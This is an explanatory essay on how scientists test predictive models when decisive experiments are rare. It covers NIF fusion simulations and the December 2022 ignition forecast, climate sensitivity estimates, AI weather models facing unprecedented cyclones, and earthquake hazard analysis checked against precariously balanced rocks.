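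By the summer, the department's outside reviewers considered ignition that year "highly unlikely", according to Crandall's (2012) summary in *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign*. The codes had predicted that the current designs would ignite or at least show substantial alpha heating. The reviewers considered the gap between the codes' predictions and the experimental results the most important problem, because it left the team without a reliable way to choose its next experiments.

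Part of the gap came from a cliff, a point past which yield drops sharply, of the kind that weapons designers worry about. To make the shell implode at the planned 370 kilometres per second, the X-rays must burn most of it away. But a thin shell can break up and mix into the fuel, which lowers the yield. The designers had expected mixing to become a problem only below 0.28 milligrams of remaining shell, but in the experiments the yield fell sharply once less than 0.40 milligrams remained, at speeds above 300 kilometres per second.

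The review also reports that modellers had been adjusting the simulated X-ray flux by up to 60%, with a correction that varied during the shot, to match the measured motion of the capsule. Shortly before the review, a better description of how the shell material behaves under pressure reduced the correction to about 20%. Most of the adjustment had apparently been compensating for an error in how the shell was modelled.

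### What the simulations left out

After a shot, physicists could simulate it again using what they had measured. *New NIF Implosion Models Reduce Discrepancies* (Osolin, 2015), which describes work by Dan Clark and colleagues at Livermore, reported that even these simulations overpredicted the yields by factors of 3 to 10. For the shot of 21 March 2012, which had compressed the fuel more than any other, a one-dimensional simulation, which treats the capsule as a perfect sphere, gave 125 times the measured yield. The best two-dimensional simulations published earlier gave 15 times, and a new three-dimensional one gave 1.5 times.

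The overpredictions by factors of 3 to 10 had persisted in earlier high-resolution three-dimensional simulations, so adding a third dimension was not enough to correct the codes. The new simulations also included effects that physicists had identified, or found to be larger than expected, since the campaign. The X-rays pushed on the capsule unevenly, the thin plastic membrane (the "tent") that held the capsule in place disturbed the implosion, and in some shots more shell material than expected mixed into the fuel.

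Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion*, reproduce part of a 2016 paper in which Clark's group took the March 2012 shot apart. The group simulated the flaws separately and then together. The measured yield was 4.2 × 10¹⁴ neutrons. (The first ratio below differs from the earlier 125 because the group had revised its simulations.)

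| Flaws in the simulation | Simulated yield (neutrons) | Ratio to measured yield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 × 10¹⁶ | 79 |
| Rough capsule surface only | about 6.6 × 10¹⁵ | 16 |
| Uneven X-rays only | 3.9 × 10¹⁵ | 9 |
| Tent only | 2.2 × 10¹⁵ | 5 |
| All flaws, two dimensions | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 2.6 |
| All flaws, three dimensions | 6.0 × 10¹⁴ | 1.4 |

Adding the flaws to the two-dimensional simulation cut the yield by a factor of 30, while going from two dimensions to three cut it by a further factor of less than two. The separate effects do not multiply. Roughness alone cut the yield by a factor of 5, uneven X-rays by 8 and the tent by 15, which would give a combined factor of 600 if each acted independently. The ranking of the effects also changes between designs. In a shot of September 2013 with a different laser pulse, uneven X-rays alone cut the yield by a factor of 20 and the tent by only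 5. A single correction factor fitted to the first design would therefore have worked poorly for the second.

Clark's group knew the measured yield when it ran these simulations, so the close match is weaker evidence than a correct forecast would be. The tent, one of the effects missing from the earlier simulations, offers a better test. According to S&TR's *Cracking the Fusion Code(s)* (2025), an article in Livermore's own magazine, scientists had feared for years before NIF opened that the tent could cause trouble, but in 2007 they lacked the computing power to simulate it. In 2014 they simulated it with HYDRA, one of the laboratory's main fusion codes, and found that the tent scarred the capsule. The designers changed the way the tent held the capsule, and performance improved as predicted.

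*DOE/NNSA Releases Two Important Reports and Status and Plans for Inertial Fusion* (2016) records that the NNSA asked twenty experts to review the programme three years after the campaign. The review said the codes "are not capturing the necessary physics" to predict ignition with confidence. It blamed the failure on poor management of the science and on the fact that people had not appreciated this shortcoming. By then the agency was asking whether NIF could ignite at all in its current configuration, and it had set itself a 2020 deadline for an answer.

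### Ten years of full experiments

Bodner told AIP in 2016 that the review had vindicated him. He was right about the trouble with symmetry, but the same laser, using the same indirect method, eventually ignited a target. Livermore achieved this by changing the design and firing again. A different laser pulse made the implosions more stable, and by 2013 the team had demonstrated alpha heating. The team later replaced plastic capsules with diamond ones, then made the capsules larger relative to the hohlraum. On 8 August 2021 a shot released 1.35 MJ, about 0.7 times the laser energy. Hurricane, Callahan and colleagues (2022), four of the Livermore physicists involved, noted that the design was very different from the one originally planned for the campaign.

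When the team tried to repeat the shot, they found that the design was extremely sensitive to small differences in the capsules and in how the laser fired. In 2022 Livermore raised the laser's energy from 1.9 to 2.05 MJ, which allowed a slightly thicker shell that tolerated defects better. On 5 December that year, a shot at the higher energy released 3.15 MJ from fusion. NIF has ignited several more targets since.

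### The forecast for December 2022

The disappointing repeats were useful because they showed how much the results of a single design varied. A Livermore group used them to forecast the December shot. *Predicting N221204 observables from an ensemble of N210808 simulations*, by Kruse, Kur and colleagues, describes the method. The group simulated the August 2021 shot tens of thousands of times in two dimensions, varying its flaws, and trained a neural network to imitate the code, since the next step needed far more runs than the code could supply. They then worked backwards from the measurements to find which combinations of flaws could have produced each result. From all the shots together, they estimated a probability distribution of the flaws that tend to occur at NIF.

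To forecast the new design's performance, the group assumed that it would have much the same flaws. They needed only a small set of new simulations to adapt the network. A few days before the shot, they told the laboratory's leaders that the chance of ignition was just over 50%. In 2023 the laboratory published the figure as 50.2%, compared with 17.3% for the August 2021 design. In slides from later that year, Kustowski and colleagues put the two figures at 48% and 7%.

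The research paper on the forecast, published in *Science* in August 2025, gives a higher probability, which Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* reports as 74%. The Gizmodo article also mentions that later changes to the model's physics had raised a figure from 50% to 70%. The 74% therefore seems to have been recalculated after the shot, which would make the figure of about 50% the out-of-sample forecast. A success is only about 1.5 times as likely if the true chance was 74% as if it was 50%, so one success can hardly distinguish between them.

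The forecast was still an advance on 2012, because the group had stated its uncertainty beforehand and the measured yield fell inside the range it considered most likely. But it was also a much easier prediction, since the laser energy rose by 8% between the two designs, compared with at least fifteenfold from Nova to NIF. The repeats had sampled the random variation between shots, but they could not reveal an error that would appear only in the new design. Kelli Humbird, a member of the group, said at the time that one good prediction does not validate a model.

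More forecasts would make a better test of the codes. Kustowski and colleagues reported that later shots with the 2.05 MJ design agreed with their predictions, and they gave three untried designs 83%, 93% and 74% chances of ignition. If the 83% figure is right, about one in six shots with that design should fail, so a long enough series could show whether such estimates are too high or too low. The group has since begun to test its model on shots at 2.2 MJ. Humbird, Gaffney and Kur, in *Predicting performance variability of National Ignition Facility experiments*, still call truly predictive models a challenge. Simulations often reproduce a shot well after their uncertain inputs have been tuned to match it, but a forecast requires knowing those inputs beforehand.

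### Does the failure cast doubt on warheads?

David Sharp and Merri Wood-Schultz, two retired fellows of Los Alamos, argued in the journal *Comparative Strategy* in 2017 that the ignition programme's experience bears on the programme that maintains US warheads without nuclear tests. They call a risk uncontrolled if a programme has no proven way to find out that its system does not work. For most of its life, they wrote, the ignition programme relied on simulations and on experiments with parts of the system, and its errors came to light only when full experiments began near the end. The warhead programme relies on the same kinds of evidence, and in their view only a nuclear test could show that its expectations are badly wrong.

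The codes are related too. Laser Focus World's *NRC panel offers strategy for inertial fusion* traces the discrepancies at NIF to models developed to describe the physics of thermonuclear weapons. But Bodner considers conditions at NIF so different from those in a weapon that extrapolating between them would be "outrageously irresponsible". If he is right, we can learn as little about weapon codes from the failure at NIF as we could have from a success.

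Deeney replied in 2012 that the failure raised no concern for the stockpile, because the laboratories can tie their weapon codes to many past nuclear tests. This is a strong argument for warheads that have hardly changed, since their designs have exploded successfully, while no laboratory target had ever ignited as of 2010. Also, Sharp and Wood-Schultz's argument concerns whether anyone would notice an error, not how likely one is. For a close copy of a tested warhead, the probability of an error could be low even though nobody can check it.

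The reply weakens as warheads age and engineers replace their parts. Sharp and Wood-Schultz point out that modellers calibrate a code because some of its predictions have failed, and that only experiments can show whether the calibration still holds when conditions change. The relative importance of the tent and the uneven X-rays reversed between two NIF designs eighteen months apart. Crandall, who had helped oversee NIF, said in 2016 that its failure had made weapons scientists more cautious about extrapolating from old test data. NIF's designers could correct their mistakes by firing complete targets for another ten years, but a test ban prevents warhead designers from testing complete warheads.

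## Projecting global warming with only one Earth

Physicists at Livermore could keep firing at new fusion targets, but climate scientists have only one Earth. People are warming it by adding carbon dioxide (CO₂) to the air, but nobody can repeat that experiment or hold everything else constant. Nobody can measure the climate of 2100 until it is too late to change the emissions that produced it.

Scientists therefore experiment on computer models. A general circulation model divides the atmosphere and oceans into a three-dimensional grid of boxes, typically about 100 kilometres wide. The computer starts with a temperature, pressure, wind and humidity for each box of air. It then moves forward in short time steps, using the conservation of energy, mass and momentum to calculate how much heat, air and water pass between neighbouring boxes.

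Most clouds are much smaller than a box, so the model cannot simulate them directly. Modellers instead write approximate formulas that estimate, for example, how much of a box is cloudy from its average temperature and humidity. They calibrate these formulas, often so that the simulated planet absorbs and emits about as much energy as satellites measure. Unlike the conservation laws, a cloud formula calibrated to today's climate may not hold on a warmer Earth.

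Modellers also have to assume how emissions will change, which depends on people rather than physics. The result is a projection, a prediction that applies only if emissions change as assumed.

### Checking old projections against later warming

Simulating the past century is a weak test of a climate model, because modellers already knew the measured temperatures and may have calibrated the model to match them. Temperatures measured after a projection is published provide an out-of-sample test, but this test takes decades because natural variation from year to year hides a small trend.

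Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared 17 projections of global average surface temperature, published between 1970 and 2001, with later measurements. Each comparison ran from the projection's publication until 2017, or until the projection ended if that was earlier. They counted a projection as consistent with the observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the projected and observed trends included zero. Ten were consistent, four projected too much warming and three too little.

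Some of the errors came from the assumed emissions. To separate these from errors in the physics, Hausfather and colleagues measured warming relative to forcing, the change in Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences, in watts per square metre (W/m²). They reconstructed the forcing that each projection had assumed and calculated how much the model warmed for each additional W/m². They multiplied this by 3.7 W/m², their figure for the forcing from a doubling of CO₂. They then compared the results with the same calculation for the real Earth, which combined five temperature records with 1,000 estimates of the actual forcing.

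In 1988, James Hansen's group at NASA published warming projections for three scenarios and thought the middle one perhaps the most plausible. That projection overestimated the later warming by about 54%, but its forcing also grew 27% faster than the real forcing, mainly because the group had expected more methane and halocarbons, a family of industrial gases. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives about 1.21, so for a given forcing the model warmed roughly 21% too much. Part of that excess is because model projections use air temperature everywhere, while the records use water temperature over the oceans, which makes the observed trend about 7% lower. The rest is within the uncertainty, so the corrected projection is consistent with the observations.

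After the correction, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent. Five had become consistent, and one, a 1970 projection by J. M. Mitchell that had closely matched the measured warming, had become inconsistent. Gavin Schmidt (2019), in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?*, explains that Mitchell's model was too sensitive and that he had assumed too little forcing, so the two errors cancelled. Oreskes and colleagues had warned that a match can arise this way. Schmidt, one of the comparison's four authors, adds that the correction works badly when forcing doesn't rise steadily. In Hansen's lowest scenario, forcing levels off after 2000, and that projection was inconsistent with or without the correction.

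The rise from 10 to 14 overstates how much the correction improved the match. Hausfather and colleagues also scored each projection, with 1 meaning a perfect match and 0 meaning no better than assuming no warming. The average score was 0.69 both before and after the correction. Large uncertainties also make it easier for a projection to count as consistent. The corrected score for the 2001 projection by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, could be anywhere from −0.13 to 0.98.

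These 17 projections are also not independent tests. Three came from Hansen's 1988 model, and all 17 were compared with the same history of the real Earth. Only four came directly from general circulation models. The others came from much simpler calculations of the planet's energy budget, so the record is stronger evidence about the basic physics of greenhouse warming than about the details of today's models. It is still good evidence for that physics, because scientists in the 1970s thought the world had been cooling for decades, and anyone who simply extended that trend would have predicted more cooling.

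### Why high sensitivity is hard to rule out

The oceans take centuries to warm fully, so a given forcing eventually causes more warming than is seen while the forcing is still rising. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of CO₂. It equals the forcing from that doubling divided by the feedback, the extra energy Earth sends to space per degree of warming.

Doubling CO₂ creates a forcing of about 3.9 W/m², somewhat more than Hausfather and colleagues used. Earth then warms until it loses enough extra energy to restore the balance. If it loses 1.3 W/m² more for each degree, it has to warm by 3.9/1.3 = 3.0°C. A warmer planet radiates more heat, but warming also adds water vapour, which traps heat, and melts ice, which reflects sunlight. Effects like the last two reduce the net energy loss per degree and so increase the warming.

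If the feedback is 1.0 instead of 1.3, the sensitivity is 0.9°C higher, at 3.9°C, but if the feedback is 1.6, the sensitivity is only 0.6°C lower, at 2.4°C. Reducing the feedback further, from 1.0 to 0.7, adds another 1.7°C. Even if the uncertainty about the feedback is symmetrical, the range of possible warming is therefore skewed, with a long tail of high values.

Clouds contribute most to that uncertainty because they both reflect sunlight and trap heat. Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021), in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter of the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report, estimate that changes in clouds reduce the energy loss by 0.42 W/m² per degree of warming, with a range from a reduction of 0.94 to an increase of 0.10.

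### Combining three kinds of evidence

In 1979 a US panel put climate sensitivity between 1.5 and 4.5°C, and the IPCC gave the same range in 2013. *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) narrowed the range by combining three kinds of evidence.

The first is the physics of individual feedbacks, which researchers study with satellites and detailed simulations of clouds. Sherwood and colleagues estimated the total feedback at 1.30 ± 0.44 W/m² per degree. With a forcing of 4.0 W/m², this gives a 66% chance that the sensitivity lies between 2.3 and 4.6°C. The median is 3.1°C, closer to the lower end.

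The second line of evidence is the warming since the nineteenth century. If *F* is the forcing from a doubling of CO₂, Δ*T* the warming so far, Δ*F* the forcing so far and Δ*N* the rate at which the planet is still gaining energy, the sensitivity is *F* × Δ*T*/(Δ*F* − Δ*N*). Δ*F* is hard to estimate because people have also emitted particles that cool the planet by reflecting sunlight and brightening clouds. Forster and colleagues put this effect between 0.6 and 2.0 W/m². If the cooling has been strong, a smaller net forcing caused the observed warming and the sensitivity must be higher. The historical record is therefore much better evidence against a very low sensitivity than against a very high one. The pattern of warming across the oceans may also change later in a way that increases the sensitivity.

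The third kind of evidence is past climates, which serve as natural analogues. About three million years ago, in the Pliocene, the air contained roughly 375 parts per million of CO₂, compared with 284 before industrialisation, and the world was perhaps 3°C warmer. On a logarithmic scale, this difference in CO₂ is 0.40 of a doubling. Sherwood and colleagues multiplied the forcing by 1.4 to include other greenhouse gases, the response by 1.5 to include slow changes such as shrinking ice sheets, and the result by 1.06 to match their definition of sensitivity. These factors bring the total to the equivalent of 0.89 of a doubling. Dividing 3°C by 0.89 gives about 3.4°C of warming per doubling. Their full calculation, which allows for uncertainty in every number, gives a best estimate of 3.2°C.

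The last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, limits the high end more tightly because ice cores preserve air from that time. A sensitivity as high as 6°C would require the ice age to have been 7°C colder than the recent past, which is at the extreme of published estimates, and the ice sheets to have contributed less than half as much cooling as most studies suggest.

For each kind of evidence, Sherwood and colleagues calculated how well every possible sensitivity would explain it, then combined the results by multiplying them together using Bayes's rule. The three kinds of evidence can give different ranges and still be consistent. If one shows that the sensitivity is above 3°C and another that it is between 0 and 4°C, together they place it between 3 and 4°C. But their errors must be independent, or a shared mistake will be counted twice as confirmation. Sherwood and colleagues also repeated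 the calculation, leaving out a different kind of evidence each time.

| Evidence used | 66% range (°C) | 90% range (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 2.6–3.9 | 2.3–4.7 |
| Without feedback physics | 2.4–4.1 | 2.0–5.2 |
| Without historical warming | 2.3–3.7 | 2.0–4.6 |
| Without past climates | 2.6–4.6 | 2.2–6.4 |

Leaving out any one kind of evidence hardly changes the low end of the 90% range for climate sensitivity, but leaving out past climates raises the top from 4.7 to 6.4°C. So confidence that very high sensitivity is unlikely depends heavily on reconstructions of past temperatures.

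In the IPCC's assessment, Forster and colleagues reached a best estimate of 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. They had only medium confidence in the upper limit of 5°C. Their estimate does not independently confirm the 2020 assessment, which informed the IPCC's and drew on much of the same evidence.

Sherwood and colleagues looked for mistakes that could affect more than one kind of evidence. The most serious candidate involves the tropical oceans, where warm regions have warmed more, relative to cool ones, than models predicted. If this pattern is a lasting effect of CO₂ and not a temporary variation, the estimates from feedback physics and from historical warming are both too high. Allowing for such a shared error widened the 90% range from those two kinds of evidence only slightly, from 2.2–6.9°C to 2.1–7.4°C. This small change is reassuring, but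 they had to assume the size of the shared error.

The range also depends on statistical judgements. When Sherwood and colleagues began by treating all sensitivities up to 20°C as equally probable, instead of all values of the feedbacks, the 66% range became 2.8–4.5°C. Nic Lewis, an independent researcher, combined the evidence differently and got much lower values. Skeptical Science's *Climate Sensitivity* (2025) discusses his critique. Sherwood and colleagues also did not allow for the geographical pattern of cooling in their ice-age evidence, and *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates* (2024) reports lower values after including it.

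### A better match to today's clouds

Around 2020, several new general circulation models had sensitivities above the range that the combined evidence supported. Forster and colleagues trace some of these high values to changes in how the models represent clouds outside the tropics. Modellers had made the changes to bring the simulated clouds closer to satellite observations, so improving the match to the present climate made the extrapolation worse in at least some models.

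A model that is too sensitive to CO₂ can still reproduce twentieth-century warming if it also exaggerates the cooling from airborne particles, so comparing models with recent warming does not always expose the error. Earlier climates provide a harder test because particles, greenhouse gases and ice differed from today's in ways they did not during the twentieth century.

Jiang Zhu and colleagues applied that test to CESM2, a leading American model with a sensitivity above 5°C, in *High climate sensitivity in CMIP6 model not supported by paleoclimate* (2020). They simulated the Early Eocene, a warm period about 50 million years ago. According to ENN, an environmental news service, the model produced land temperatures above 55°C. Fossils show, however, that rainforests thrived in the American tropics at the time. An earlier version of the model, with a sensitivity of 4.2°C, had simulated the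 period well.

CESM2 also simulated the last ice age as much too cold. In *LGM Paleoclimate Constraints Inform Cloud Parameterizations and Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity in CESM2*, Zhu, Otto-Bliesner and colleagues (2022) describe this failure and use it to examine the model's cloud formulas. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but once modellers choose formulas because they reproduce the ice age, the ice age is no longer an out-of-sample test of those formulas.

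Past climates are also limited as tests because feedbacks can change with the climate, as *The radiative feedback continuum from Snowball Earth to an ice-free hothouse* notes. A feedback that depends on huge ice sheets, for example, may be weaker in a world that has already lost most of its ice. Researchers therefore have to correct for these differences, partly with models, before they apply results from past climates to the coming century.

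### Calibration, shared errors and abrupt change

One objection to climate models is that their builders knew how much the world had warmed. Sherwood and colleagues accept that modellers may have chosen particle effects that matched the historical record, or discarded plausible models that did not fit it, so they avoided using the models' sensitivities as evidence and estimated the effects of particles without fitting them to past temperatures. The objection also doesn't apply to the older projections, since nobody could have calibrated a model in 1975 to the temperatures of 2010.

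A second objection concerns ensembles, sets of models that scientists run together to show a range of outcomes. Research groups borrow code and formulas from one another, so thirty models that agree do not provide thirty independent results. In a 2019 review, quoted by a reader beneath Schmidt's article, Eyring and colleagues described errors that recur across models, such as a second band of heavy rain south of the equator in the tropical Pacific that does not exist. They concluded that scientists should not give every model equal weight.

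Averaging models' estimates cannot remove an error that all the models share. Suppose that each model's estimate of sensitivity has an individual error with a standard deviation of 0.4°C and a shared error with a standard deviation of 0.3°C. The total error of a single model then has a standard deviation of √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5°C. Averaging thirty models reduces the individual part to 0.4/√30, or about 0.07°C, but the total falls only to 0.31°C. Scientists cannot estimate the shared part from the spread among the models, and it is epistemic uncertainty like that in the stockpile of identical devices. They can detect it using past climates and direct measurements, which do not depend on all the models being right in the same way, although scientists still use models to interpret this evidence.

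The third objection, abrupt change, is the hardest to answer. The IPCC's 2021 physical science assessment, *Climate Change*, says that ice-sheet collapse and abrupt changes in ocean circulation cannot be ruled out. Neither has happened since scientists began measuring global temperature, so the success of past projections is no evidence that models would predict them correctly. Sherwood and colleagues define sensitivity in a way that largely excludes changes in ice sheets. The simplest form of their equation also treats the energy loss as proportional to warming, which would be misleading near a threshold for the same reason that the standard error formula misleads weapons designers near a cliff.

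The philosopher of science Wendy Parker argues that scientists should judge a climate model by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose. On this view, a model with the rain error in the tropical Pacific may still be adequate for projecting the global average temperature, but success with that average does not make it adequate for projecting local rainfall or the frequency of floods. Scientists still have to show that the features they have tested are the ones that matter for the purpose, and they have little to test when projecting an abrupt change that has no modern precedent.

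### Removing the strongest storms

Machine-learning weather models learn from past weather how the atmosphere changes over the next few hours, most of them without using the laws of physics. The best rival or beat physics-based models in ordinary forecasts. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a model could forecast a storm stronger than any it had learned from.

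They trained a model called FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015, after removing every sample in which the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed nearly all cyclones of Category 3 and above, on a scale that ends at 5. Since it also removed a quarter of the data, they trained a control version with the same amount deleted at random but the strong storms kept. They tested the versions on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, which they defined by pressures below 970 hPa.

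The control version forecast the storms about as well as one trained on all the data. The version trained without strong cyclones forecast that the storms would almost stop strengthening, with pressures barely below 980 hPa. When the forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, the model predicted that it would weaken. Forecasters relying on this version would have expected a moderate cyclone instead of a devastating one.

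The versions scored about equally well on the usual measures, which covered global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would have had no reason to prefer one version to another.

Sun and colleagues also trained versions of the model on data that left out strong cyclones in only one ocean basin. These versions had some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms in that basin, apparently because they had learned from similar storms elsewhere. Strong storms outside the tropics had equally low central pressures, but they did not help because different physical processes drive them.

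The heavy rain in Dubai in April 2024 fits this explanation. An average of 60 millimetres fell over the area around the city in 12 hours, while the most in the training data for that area was 33. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, still predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. A third, FuXi, got the timing right but predicted less than 33. The training data included similar storms with as much rain or more in other parts of the Northern Hemisphere, and the researchers found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker ones. They did not retrain GraphCast or AIFS from scratch without those storms, which would have been very expensive, so the evidence is less direct than in the cyclone experiment.

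Newer AI models forecast cyclones much better. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained partly on a dedicated cyclone database. It predicts storm intensity better than specialised physics-based models and has run live since June 2025. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three other recent models on 178 cyclones and found that the operational ones improved forecasts in several respects. However, neither evaluation repeated the experiment of withholding the strongest storms. Another 2026 study, by Zhang and colleagues, cited in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026), found that physics-based models outperformed AI models on record-breaking extremes.

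## Estimating the shaking from rare earthquakes

Earthquake records have much the same gap as the weather data from which researchers removed the strongest cyclones. Seismologists have been able to measure the largest earthquakes reliably only since about 1950. The designers of a nuclear plant want to know the strongest shaking it would experience in 10,000 years, and nobody can set off a great earthquake to find out.

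Seismologists once hoped to predict individual earthquakes. In 1985 the US Geological Survey (USGS) predicted with 95% confidence that an earthquake of about magnitude 6 would strike near Parkfield, California, before 1993. Such earthquakes had struck there roughly every 22 years, most recently in 1966. The USGS installed instruments to watch for warning signs, but they detected none before the earthquake came in 2004. As Stein, Geller and Liu explain in *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it* (2012), most seismologists have given up such predictions and instead estimate the probability of shaking over decades.

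### Adding up the hazard

The usual method is probabilistic seismic hazard analysis, which dates from 1968. Analysts list the faults and areas near a site that could produce earthquakes. For each of these sources they estimate how often earthquakes occur and what share of them have each magnitude. A ground-motion model, a formula fitted to recordings of past earthquakes, then gives the range of shaking to expect at the site from an earthquake of a given magnitude and distance. Finally, the analysts add up the yearly rates at which all the sources together would produce shaking *Y* stronger than some level *y*:

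λ(*y*) = Σᵢ νᵢ Σₘ *P*ᵢ(*m*) × *P*(*Y* > *y* | *m*, *r*ᵢ)

Here νᵢ is the yearly number of earthquakes from source *i*, and *P*ᵢ(*m*) is the share of them with magnitude *m*. The last factor is the chance that an earthquake of that magnitude, at the source's distance *r*ᵢ, shakes the site harder than *y*. If earthquakes can start at various points along a fault, the analysts also sum over the distances.

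Suppose one fault produces a magnitude 7 earthquake every 200 years on average, and each has a 10% chance of shaking the site harder than 0.5 g, half the acceleration of gravity. Another fault produces a magnitude 6 earthquake every 50 years on average, each with a 1% chance of doing so. The combined rate of shaking above 0.5 g is 0.10/200 + 0.01/50 = 0.0007 a year, or once in about 1,400 years. Repeating the calculation for other levels of shaking gives a hazard curve, which shows how the rate falls as the shaking gets stronger.

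Building codes often state the hazard as the probability that shaking will exceed a given level during the life of a building. If such events occur independently at a constant average rate λ, the chance of at least one in *T* years is 1 − e^(−λ*T*). For a 10% chance in 50 years, λ = −ln(0.9)/50, or about 0.0021 a year. The return period, the average time between such events, is the inverse of this rate, about 475 years. A 2% chance in 50 years corresponds to a return period of about 2,475 years. Because the events are not evenly spaced, the chance that the 475-year shaking occurs at least once in the next 475 years is only 63%.

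Analysts are seldom sure of the inputs. The Diablo Canyon nuclear plant stands near the Hosgri fault on the coast of central California. For its hazard study, analysts considered five speeds at which the two sides of the fault might be moving past each other, from 0.6 to 3.1 millimetres a year. They also used several ground-motion models, whose estimates of the median shaking 5 kilometres from a magnitude 7 earthquake ranged from 0.27 to 0.50 g.

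Hazard analysts combine alternative assumptions in a logic tree. Each alternative is a branch, weighted by experts' confidence in it, and each path through the tree produces its own hazard curve. Some studies have more than a million paths (Rood, Rood and colleagues, *Earthquake Hazard Uncertainties Improved Using Precariously Balanced Rocks*, 2020). The spread between the curves represents epistemic uncertainty, but only about the alternatives that the analysts thought to include.

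### Many places instead of one long record

Directly testing a hazard curve's rate for the 475-year shaking would take about 12,000 years at a single site. The relative error in a count of random events is one over the square root of the count, so an instrument would have to record that shaking about 25 times to estimate its rate to within about 20%.

Ground-motion models pool recordings from many places. Most of the variation in these recordings is between sites shaken by the same few well-recorded earthquakes. Hazard analysts treat this variation as if it were variation at a single site from one earthquake to the next. Statisticians call this an ergodic assumption, because in an ergodic process the values at many places at one time have the same distribution as the values at one place over time.

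Anderson and Brune, in *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, describe a hypothetical site where the assumption fails, 15 kilometres from a fault that produces only magnitude 8 earthquakes. The model they use gives a typical acceleration of 0.36 g, with about 2.3% of values exceeding 0.85 g. If each earthquake is an independent draw from this distribution, the chance that at least one of the next 20 exceeds 0.85 g is 1 − 0.977^20, or about 37%. But the waves always travel through the same rock to reach the site. If every earthquake shook the site in exactly the same way, the chance would stay at 2.3% however many there were.

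The ordinary analysis then treats epistemic uncertainty as aleatory. In this example, that error exaggerates the danger over long periods, although an unlucky site could receive 0.85 g every time. Real earthquakes fall between the two extremes, and Anderson and Brune acknowledge conflicting evidence about where.

The spread in the ground-motion models caused a more obvious problem at Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste repository. USGS's *Extreme ground motions and Yucca Mountain* (2013) traces the problem to the extension of a 1998 hazard study to shaking with a yearly probability of one in 100 million, or one in 10,000 over 10,000 years. The models used a distribution with no upper limit, so the estimated shaking kept growing as the probability fell, reaching about 10 g at very low probabilities. Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues report in *Report of the Workshop on Extreme Ground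 Motions at Yucca Mountain* (2006) that no instrument had ever recorded such motions from an earthquake and that some seismologists thought them physically impossible.

Andrews, Hanks and Whitney (2007), in *Physical limits on ground motion at Yucca Mountain*, looked for a physical upper limit on the shaking at the site. They assumed that the nearby fault broke in the worst possible way, so that waves from all its parts reached the site together and reinforced one another. They also allowed for the rock giving way under the strain. They calculated a maximum ground speed of about 3.6 metres per second, according to United Press International's *Yucca Mountain* (2007). That is close to the most intense motion ever recorded, and engineers could feasibly design for it. Such limits can be used to identify absurdly high estimates, but Rood and colleagues consider them too high to be useful for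 most structures.

### Rocks that have not fallen

Some boulders stand on bases so narrow that strong shaking would topple them. If one has stood for thousands of years, such shaking has probably not occurred there in that time. If a hazard model implies toppling shaking every 2,000 years on average, a rock that has stood for 20,000 years would have had a chance of about e^(−10), or one in 22,000, of surviving. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that shaking strong enough to topple this rock occurs on average no more than three times in 20,000 years, or about once in 6,700 years.

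Anderson and Brune reported that horizontal shaking of about 0.4 g could topple rocks at Lovejoy Buttes, 15 kilometres from the San Andreas fault. The rocks were around 10,000 years old and had stood through many large earthquakes, yet published hazard maps gave 1.2 to 1.6 g close to faults for a return period of 2,475 years. They attributed the discrepancy to the ergodic assumption, but acknowledged that the toppling calculations might be wrong or that large San Andreas earthquakes might shake the ground less than the models implied. They thought it possible but unlikely that the rocks had survived by chance.

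Rood and colleagues (2020) were more careful about both the strength and the age of their rocks. They examined seven rocks on old sea stacks at Double Rock, near Diablo Canyon and about 6 kilometres from the Hosgri fault. They built three-dimensional models from photographs and calculated each rock's chance of toppling at different strengths of shaking, using formulas that other researchers had checked on shaking tables. The most fragile rock had a 50% chance of toppling at 0.45 g. An older method would have given it a single threshold of 0.23 g, which might have led them to reject sound hazard models.

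The researchers dated the rocks by measuring beryllium-10, which cosmic rays slowly produce in exposed stone. The amount in a surface shows how long ago a neighbouring block fell away and exposed it. The youngest cluster among 31 samples put the age of the rocks' present shapes at 21,000 years, give or take 2,400. Samples from a modern sea stack contained little beryllium-10, so the older surfaces probably also started with little.

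The team then removed every path through the logic tree that gave the most fragile rock less than a 5% chance of surviving. This lowered the mean estimate for a 10,000-year return period by 27%, from 1.02 to 0.74 g. The range between the 5th and 95th percentiles shrank by 49%, from 0.47–1.51 g to 0.44–0.97 g. The hazard model had already dropped the ergodic assumption, so that assumption cannot explain why its higher estimates failed this test.

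The size of the reduction depends on a single rock whose strength and age are uncertain, so the mean could fall by anywhere from 8% to 51%. The team also could not tell why no more blocks had fallen in the last 17,000 years. They suspect a lack of strong shaking, but the climate became warmer and drier around the start of that period, which may have slowed erosion.

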